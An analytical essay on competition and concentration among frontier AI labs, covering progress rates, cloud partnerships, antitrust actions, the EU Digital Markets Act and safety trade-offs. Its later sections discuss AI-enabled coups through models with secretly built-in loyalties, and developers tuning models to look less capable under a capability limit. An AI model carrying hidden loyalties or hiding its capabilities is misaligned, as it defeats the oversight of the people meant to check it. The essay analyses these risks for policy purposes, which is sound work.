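When METR included models from all developers, progress was 1.4 times as fast as before, compared with 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Neither explanation would mean that Anthropic is pulling ahead. OpenAI's agents also improved quickly that year, and better chips and published methods can speed up every lab at once. Rapid progress at all the leading labs suggests that AI research is accelerating,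 but it doesn't show that the leader gains the most.

Open-weight models provide a rough measure of how quickly others follow. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), put the best of them about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The lag was nearly ten months around December 2024, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*. Even if frontier progress is now 1.9 times as fast, three months of progress today equals just under six months at the old pace, so open-weight models have also come closer in capability.

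These figures depend on the test. Developers can see the questions in public benchmarks and tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The three-month figure may therefore understate how far behind the followers are.

All these lags compare models that outsiders can use, but the intelligence feedback loop depends on the models a lab has internally. A lab that keeps its best model to itself for six months looks six months further behind than it is, and it can use that model for research during that time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could conclude that its pace had not changed, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear only when its internal models are included. Outsiders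 cannot compare public and internal models in this way across labs.

Even METR could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic removed that evidence on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic evidently believes it has knowledge that its rivals lack, but nobody outside the company can judge how large an advantage this gives it.

### Chips, cloud computing and applications

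Vertical integration can concentrate a market even if no lab has a lasting technical lead. Upstream, it combines models with the chips and data needed to make them. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Amazon and Microsoft have been developing theirs. Nvidia, the dominant chip supplier, offers its own models. Google, Meta and xAI train models on data from their own online services while restricting other developers' access to it. Downstream, Google and Microsoft have built models into their email and office software, so the developer of a better assistant must persuade customers to pay for it on top of the software they already have.

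Contracts can have similar effects without a merger. In October 2024 OpenAI asked the investors in its funding round, who included Nvidia, not to invest in its rivals.

A cloud company that develops its own models can harm a competing lab by refusing it computing capacity, delivering late or charging more. If the company would make $2 billion in profit by supplying the lab, refusing makes financial sense only if its own models gain more than $2 billion in profit from the customers the lab loses. With several other good labs in the market, many of those customers would go to them instead, so the incentive to shut out a rival is strongest when few developers remain.

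Korinek and Vipra acknowledge that integration can also benefit customers. When two companies in a chain both have market power, each adds its own markup. Suppose buyers would take 100 units of a service if it were free and one fewer for every dollar added to the price, and each unit costs $20 to produce. If a monopoly supplier sets its price first and a monopoly seller then adds a markup, buyers pay $80. A merged monopoly would charge $60, sell twice as much and earn a third more profit than the two companies combined.

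Joint ownership can also improve coordination. A lab that adapts its software to one company's chips may face higher prices once it cannot easily switch to another supplier. If one company owns both the lab and the chipmaker, that risk disappears, and engineers can design the chips and models together.

### How the partnerships have changed

Microsoft had invested close to $14 billion in OpenAI by late 2024 and was its exclusive cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was also developing its own models, could use this position to "strangle" OpenAI. In January 2025 Microsoft exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new computing capacity, and in October 2025 it gave up that right too. It kept a stake of about 27%, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI can now use other suppliers, but it still depends heavily on Microsoft.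 Microsoft also sells models from xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and, more recently, Anthropic through Azure.

Anthropic named Google Cloud as its preferred provider in 2023. Demirer and colleagues report that Amazon has since invested $8 billion in Anthropic and become its primary training partner, and that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to one million of Google's TPUs. Google is an investor in Anthropic, a supplier to it and a competitor. Having several suppliers makes it harder for any one of them to cut Anthropic off, although a lab cannot move work on this scale quickly.

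Google keeps tighter control of its own models. On OpenRouter, only Google offered Gemini, while several providers offered Claude.

xAI, which Korinek and Vipra used to show that newcomers could still reach the frontier, is no longer independent. It became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, according to International Business Times UK (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. SpaceX also owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI ranked in September 2026 as the largest operating AI data centre. It then bought the coding tool Cursor and renamed it Grok Build, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build* (2026). One company now controls a data centre, a frontier lab and an application through which programmers use models.

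Model developers used to compete for Cursor as a customer. Cursor's new owner has a reason to favour xAI's Grok models, and programmers' use of the tool could provide data for improving them. Integration has not yet put xAI ahead, however. In November Musk said the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. xAI's history still shows that a newcomer with enough money can enter the market, but it is weaker evidence that one can remain a separate company.

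### Early access to the strongest models

A developer can also influence competition in other industries by choosing who gets a new model first. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 to companies including the language-learning service Duolingo, the payments company Stripe and the bank Morgan Stanley. Korinek and Vipra point out that this gave those companies an advantage over their competitors. By 2026 the OECD was warning that selective access to the most capable models could favour large incumbents in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

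Leading models often stay in front for only a few months, so a company that always receives new models three months early could spend much of its time with better tools than its competitors, even if everyone eventually gets the same ones. Developers may have good security reasons for a limited release, but those reasons don't reduce the disadvantage to the companies left waiting.

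## The proposed remedies, AI safety and concentrated power

Korinek and Vipra tie most of their remedies to particular causes of concentration, because a remedy for one cause may leave others untouched. A data-sharing rule, for example, does nothing about an exclusive cloud contract, and blocking a merger does not change customers' habits. Of the drawbacks listed in the table, Korinek and Vipra discuss those for privacy, safety and efficiency. The others are inferences from how such rules work.

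| Cause | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Data feedback loop | Public datasets, sometimes compulsory data sharing | Less privacy |
| Customers' inertia | Common interfaces, one subscription for several models | Standards may hold back new features |
| Intelligence feedback loop | Disclosure of research, quick outside access to the best tools | Safety risks, weaker incentives |
| Vertical integration | Review of mergers, investments and exclusive contracts | Lost efficiencies |
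| Unequal access | Similar terms for similar customers, as for electricity | Less freedom to restrict risky uses |

The conflict with privacy already exists in European law. EU data protection rules restrict transfers of personal data between companies, which helps users but also favours whichever company holds the most data. Korinek and Vipra suggest making large companies keep some data in silos, so that they could not use data from one service to train a model elsewhere in the group. They also favour federated learning, in which a model learns from data that stays with its separate owners.

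Compulsory disclosure could discourage the research it is meant to spread. Suppose a new training method costs $1 billion to develop and earns its inventor $250 million for every month that rivals lack it. The inventor needs a four-month lead to break even, so a rule requiring disclosure after one month would make the project unprofitable.

None of the remedies in the table lowers the fixed cost of a frontier model, which is the starting point for the paper's forecast of concentration. Korinek and Vipra mention public funding for university research, but that would not pay for a frontier lab. If the market is a natural monopoly, keeping a second developer in it means paying the fixed cost twice. Lower prices and more innovation may make that worthwhile, but the paper does not estimate when.

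### The stronger measures of 2023

The 2023 draft dealt with this problem more directly. Vipra and Korinek wanted regulators to keep the market open to newcomers and, in case few entered, to regulate the most capable models somewhat like public utilities.

Korinek and Vipra's proposed break-ups would have separated a company's functions, and they pointed to the Glass-Steagall Act, a US law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. One option was to bar investors in frontier labs from also investing in computing power or search, which would have ruled out the stakes that Microsoft and Google held. Unlike splitting a lab in two, this would not duplicate the fixed cost of a model, but it would lose the benefits of integration.

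Under the proposals, a developer might also need a licence, with conditions on safety, prices and quality of service. Vipra and Korinek borrowed another idea from banking, where large banks must hold capital in proportion to their risks. They proposed that frontier developers be required to invest in safety research in proportion to the dangers of their models. Spending is easier to check than safety, but a company could meet the requirement by relabelling ordinary research as safety research.

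Korinek and Vipra had doubts about price caps. A regulator may not know a developer's true costs, and a company that must pass on every saving has little reason to cut costs. If the permitted return is too high, the company invests too much, and if political pressure pushes the return too low, investment or quality suffers. Caps would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, and at that rate a cap set at today's cost would be 3.6 times the actual cost in six months.

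Any of these rules could also favour large companies, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A cost of $50 million a year would be 0.5% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $100 million.

Every version of the paper includes a milder proposal that AI services should follow the same rules on liability, licensing and professional ethics as people doing the same work. Korinek and Vipra give the example of US hospitals where nurses risk punishment if they override an algorithm that turns out to be right, so they may follow it against their own judgement. Neutral liability rules would remove that pressure, and would stop AI services from winning business just because they face looser legal requirements.

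### What authorities have done

Authorities have studied the partnerships between labs and cloud companies more than they have restrained them. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff put the total investment at more than $20 billion. The cloud companies had gained shares of revenue and rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. The staff warned that the deals could affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers, but the report ordered no changes.

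Two commissioners dissented in part. Ferguson's *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) opened with AI's promise for innovation and growth. He became chair of the agency three days later. In August, Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain under the new administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger. It found that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control. The authority warned against reading this as approval of the partnership. Six months earlier it had treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection AI's staff as a merger, but cleared the deal. Merger law can therefore cover some deals that are not formal takeovers, as Korinek and Vipra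 wanted, but it may not cover a partnership that becomes closer gradually.

The closest match to Korinek and Vipra's data-sharing remedy came from a case about search. In September 2025, US judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share part of its search index and user data with qualified competitors. He also banned exclusive distribution contracts, including those for Google's Gemini assistant, but refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026.

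The EU has also addressed competition in AI by scrutinizing companies already powerful in other markets. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Meta's restrictions on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must open Android features and search data to competitors, including AI companies. These cases concern distribution and data, which an established company can use to shut out even a good model.

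### Does the Digital Markets Act take three years?

The Google proceedings fall under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Korinek and Vipra wrote that a company must meet the criteria for a gatekeeper for three years before the Commission can designate it as one, and doubted that this process was fast enough for AI.

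The Act's text is more flexible. Article 3 presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain thresholds. These include either yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. They also include having at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. A service that first reached those user numbers in 2025 would therefore meet this test only after the end of 2027.

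But Article 3(8) also lets the Commission designate a company that misses these thresholds, including the three-year requirement for the automatic presumption, if a market investigation shows that it is an important gateway with a lasting position. The Commission can also designate a company that will foreseeably gain such a position in the near future, though fewer duties may then apply. It aims to finish these investigations within 12 months. In November 2025, it began such investigations into the cloud services of Amazon and Microsoft.

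A bigger obstacle is that the Act's list of covered services includes search engines, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not foundation models. A chatbot might qualify as a search engine or a virtual assistant, but a model that other companies build into their products fits less easily. Adding a new category would require legislation.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, not the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) report in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that its search function has 159.1 million users in the EU. OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. These duties do not require it to treat competitors equally. Since the DMA also covers search engines, the classification could still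 make a later gatekeeper case easier.

### The case for holding back

Prices and technical leadership have changed quickly without much help from regulators. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position at OpenAI, although regulators' scrutiny may have encouraged it. Partnerships with cloud companies can also create competition. Anthropic, for example, might not have reached the frontier without money and computing power from Amazon and Google. A ban on such deals in 2023 could have left fewer frontier labs today.

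Rules can also limit a region's access to the technology. Korinek and Vipra note that Google and Anthropic released early models late in Europe, and warn of an "intelligence divide" if heavy regulation drives developers away or holds back European ones.

The argument for acting early is that some mistakes are hard to reverse. Once a buyer has absorbed a start-up's staff and trade secrets, undoing the merger does not restore the old competitor. That is a reason to review mergers and exclusive contracts carefully now, but a much weaker reason for compulsory disclosure or utility regulation, which governments could introduce later if prices rose and competitors disappeared.

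### Safety under competition and concentration

Competition can reward a developer for skimping on safety testing. Suppose three more months of testing would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $1 billion. If rivals would take $2 billion of its profits during the delay, the developer has a reason to release the model early. A monopolist might lose only $0.5 billion by waiting, because its customers have no other supplier, so it would finish the tests.

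The monopolist in this example waits only because its share of the harm is larger than the cost of delay. If its share were $0.3 billion, it would release early too. Making developers liable for the full $5 billion would give both of them a reason to wait, so governments can improve safety without accepting a monopoly. Liability works less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible, so compulsory testing before release may be necessary in such cases.

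Open-weight models intensify competition, but a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. Vipra and Korinek described how researchers used the published weights of Meta's Llama to devise attacks that also worked on closed models, including ChatGPT and Claude. Korinek and Vipra think that if open models became dangerous enough, releasing them "would no longer be feasible", which would remove one of the strongest limits on the leading developers' prices.

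Concentration also brings dangers. Korinek and Vipra pointed out in their 2023 draft that a dominant company could use its monopoly profits to build powerful models sooner, and could press suppliers of chips and computing power for better terms. But a monopolist has less reason to hurry, so concentration speeds up development only if money affects the pace more than competition does.

A single supplier is also a single point of failure. If every hospital uses the same model and it fails on 1% of days, they all lose it on the same days. If they split among five models with the same failure rate, the average hospital loses its model just as often, but hospitals using other models can usually take its patients. The protection is smaller if all five models run on one company's cloud or share a flaw from similar training data.

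Vipra and Korinek also worried about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. A few large developers are easier to monitor than many small ones, but each has more money for lobbying and more expertise that the regulator needs. "Concentrating Intelligence" later concluded that governments may have to sacrifice competition for safety. That trade-off applies to open release, but much less to testing and liability rules that cover every developer.

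### Safety agreements between rivals

Labs could also agree among themselves to slow down. They might set a shared limit on their models' capabilities and let a lab exceed it only after showing that it has adequate safeguards.

Such a limit needs a common way to measure capability. One candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is easy to calculate, but it can miss skills a model gains from later training, and a developer could tune a model to appear less capable than it is.

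A competition authority would see this as rivals planning to agree on how good their products may be. US law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive is not a general defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful.

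Agreements on technology can be illegal as well. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. Unlike the carmakers, who held back something that benefited the public, AI labs would be holding back something they considered dangerous. EU law can exempt an agreement whose benefits reach consumers if the restriction is necessary and competition survives. Sharing test methods or warnings about dangerous behaviour would be much easier to defend than an agreed limit on capability.

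An agreed ceiling could either weaken or strengthen competition. It would let labs spend less on the next model without lowering the price of the current one, so their profits could rise as they would in a cartel. But lower fixed costs would also leave room for more developers, and followers could catch up while the leader waited. If only the largest labs could afford the safeguards needed to go beyond the ceiling, however, the agreement would protect them from newcomers.

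The labs could ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge their plan. A limit set by law would avoid the collusion problem and would also bind developers who refused to join. Developers in other countries could still ignore it unless their governments adopted the same limit.

### From market share to power

Korinek and Vipra base their argument about power on the potential size of the AI market. Generative AI was a tiny part of the $100 trillion world economy in 2023. If AI could do any cognitive work, and physical work through robots, its potential market would be the whole economy. They expect concentration in that market to become social and political power. But if AI changes little, they write, its market structure will be "a footnote in economic history".

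Korinek and Vipra do not model the steps in between. A technology can do most of the work without its sellers receiving most of the income. Suppose AI replaced work that now costs $50 trillion a year and cost $1 trillion to run. A monopolist might charge tens of trillions, but close competition would push the total price towards $1 trillion, and the companies using AI or their customers would keep the difference. The argument therefore depends on lasting market power as well as capable AI. It also depends on money turning into control over laws, police or armies, and the paper does not explain how that would happen.

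Korinek has since helped edit a volume that fills part of this gap. *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes a model by the economists Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton. In a country that imports AI from a monopolist, workers can lose their jobs while the monopolist's prices reduce what people can afford, so the country can end up worse off even if AI raises productivity. The model links market power to losses for a whole country, though not yet to political control.

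### Power through centralised decisions

Another chapter, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), explains how power could become concentrated among the companies that use AI, even if many companies sell it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the necessary knowledge is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this case against central planning by recording local knowledge and letting a company's headquarters process far more of it.

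Their model compares a company whose headquarters owns all the assets with one whose local managers own them. A café manager who owns the shop has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because that knowledge would still earn money if the manager left the chain. Headquarters, on the other hand, can coordinate all the shops. With N identical local units, of which headquarters can process K, central ownership is certain to produce more if

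λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Here λ is the factor by which coordination multiplies the value of extra effort, and α is the share of that value a manager could achieve alone. For a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can process 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can process all 100. The formula assumes that local knowledge can be transferred, and local ownership does better if it cannot.

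Their evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from below 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These examples show that better information can favour large companies, but they cannot show how strong this effect would be with more capable AI.

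Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that valuable knowledge is often held at headquarters. AI could give an independent restaurant the demand forecasts and stock planning that once required a large chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and expects competing and open models to limit developers' power. Wide access to AI would also make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and obtain advanced weapons.

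Whether AI favours chains or independent businesses probably depends on the industry. Competition between labs does not settle the question, because if it lowers the price of AI, it also makes central control cheaper for a large retailer.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss politics separately from their formal model. Large companies can spend more on lobbying, and companies whose AI systems select and summarise information can influence public debate. In the longer run, people may invest less in education if AI lowers its rewards, which could weaken their ability to take part in politics. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek go further in their summary of the chapter, writing that if AI makes central planning efficient, who controls the AI "becomes the central question of political economy".

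### Control of the state

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe a more direct route to concentrated power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A leader who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help. AI systems that could replace them would remove this check. The danger is greatest if the systems are loyal to one person, either openly or because someone secretly built that loyalty in during development, or if a small group has exclusive access to AI abilities such as cyberattack and military planning.

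Market share matters less on this route, because a developer with a tenth of the market could be dangerous if its models ran a country's weapons. Four equal competitors could keep prices low and still leave the most important decisions to their four chief executives, and the companies might also share investors and cloud suppliers. Competition protects customers who can switch suppliers, but it does little for workers whose labour no company needs or citizens whose government has automated its police.

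A strong state could restrain the companies through taxes, inspections and competition law, but it could also concentrate power in its own hands. If a government brought all frontier development into one national project, it would remove the private rivals and give whoever controlled the project exclusive access to the best systems. Licensing carries a milder form of the same risk, because officials could reward loyal companies and punish others.

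Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want independent checks inside both companies and governments. They recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, programming military systems to refuse illegal orders and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful capabilities. Sharing access resembles Korinek and Vipra's remedy for the intelligence feedback loop, but its purpose here is to help courts, legislatures and outside experts detect and resist attempts to seize power. Shared access could also be much narrower than open release, which would give the same capabilities to criminals and hostile states.
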